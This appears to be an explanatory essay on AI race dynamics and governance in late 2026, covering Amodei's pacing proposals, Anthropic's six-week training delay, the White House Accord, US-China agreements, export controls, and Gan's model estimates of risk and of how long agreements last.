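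Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer whose data centre burned down would still have its research and any copies of its models. States that expect attacks would also hide or disperse their data centres, making inspection harder, and a leader might hurry to finish before its rivals could strike. The threat of sabotage could be most useful as a backstop, giving each side a reason to accept inspection rather than face attack on suspicion.

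### What happened to the proposals of 2026

Amodei's essay of September 2026 called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on pace, and international cooperation. Of these, coordination on pace addresses the contest. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, and interprets their position as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without assurance that the others will too (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But companies that agreed on pace might break competition law, so Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

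On 30 November Amodei went further on his own. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer's pauses. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. By Gan's figures, a lab that stopped all work for six weeks while its rivals carried on would lose about 4% of its stake. Anthropic lost less because its smaller research projects continued.

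OpenAI responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Anthropic's delay thus remains mostly unilateral, and in Gan's model unilateral restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Amodei himself concluded that voluntary measures were not enough and proposed five principles for federal law, including risk assessments before each training run, audits, and a regulator able to ban the release of a dangerous model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes Amodei's presentation of these principles as a minimum but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy of leading by example, arguing that a company that races to the frontier to set an example also draws its rivals into the race.

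The White House Accord of 29 September does not limit the speed of AI development. Its six signatories promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but there are no penalties. Better safety work might still help. Gan estimates the effect of every lab raising the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. In this estimate, the labs feel safer and speed up, devoting 75% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

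The Accord was still not binding in early November, when IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* described it as a one-page document without enforceable federal requirements. The White House had been considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name* (2026) that such promises can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If courts judged careless developers by that standard, the Accord would make accidents more expensive. This would address the harm to others without changing the prize for winning the race.

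The talks between the United States and China have also mostly avoided the contest. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel later that month, but VOA reported that the mechanism was still not working in mid-November. Rivals can share alerts without giving up their places in the race, so an alert system should be among the easiest things for them to agree on.

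Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that this would not affect the competition for supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026), but in a Fox News interview that week he said that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules (Nieuws.nl, *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*). They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

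Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In Gan's paper on agreements, slowing the follower has two opposite effects. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter gives the leader 1.5 more months to respond to cheating, which makes an agreement easier to police. But a country that expects to do badly in an open race also gains more from cheating successfully. If the leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of half, the agreement lasts 11 months instead of 19. Export controls could therefore make it easier to police an agreement with China while giving China more to gain from breaking it.

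### Does pacing protect the leaders?

A limit on speed may benefit the companies that propose it. Chinese state media made this objection to Amodei's plan, and smaller American companies could make it too. The objection has some force because an equal delay keeps the leader in front. In the earlier example of three developers, halving everyone's speed raises the leader's chance of the prize from 47% to 61% if the odds depend on the gaps between release dates. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a large one. Competition authorities normally treat an agreement among dominant companies to produce less as a cartel.

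Gan notes that American authorities already weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against the harm to competition, and suggests that regulators separate agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices or output. Separating them would reduce the risk of a cartel without removing the leaders' advantage.

Pacing costs the leaders money too. AI shares fell in the week of Amodei's first essay, according to Martin, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. But by the time Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its listing on 19 November. That money may help Anthropic get through a slowdown more easily than a poorer rival could.

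Whether a limit favours the leaders depends partly on its form. A limit on how capable models may be, which is closer to OpenAI's proposal, would let the others catch up while the leader waited. In the example, the leader's chance would fall from 47% to 33% once all three were level. Smaller companies and China should therefore prefer this to a limit on speed, and the current leader should resist it. But with several developers level at the frontier, any secret progress would immediately put a cheat in the lead, so this form of limit, the fairest to latecomers, also needs the most inspection.
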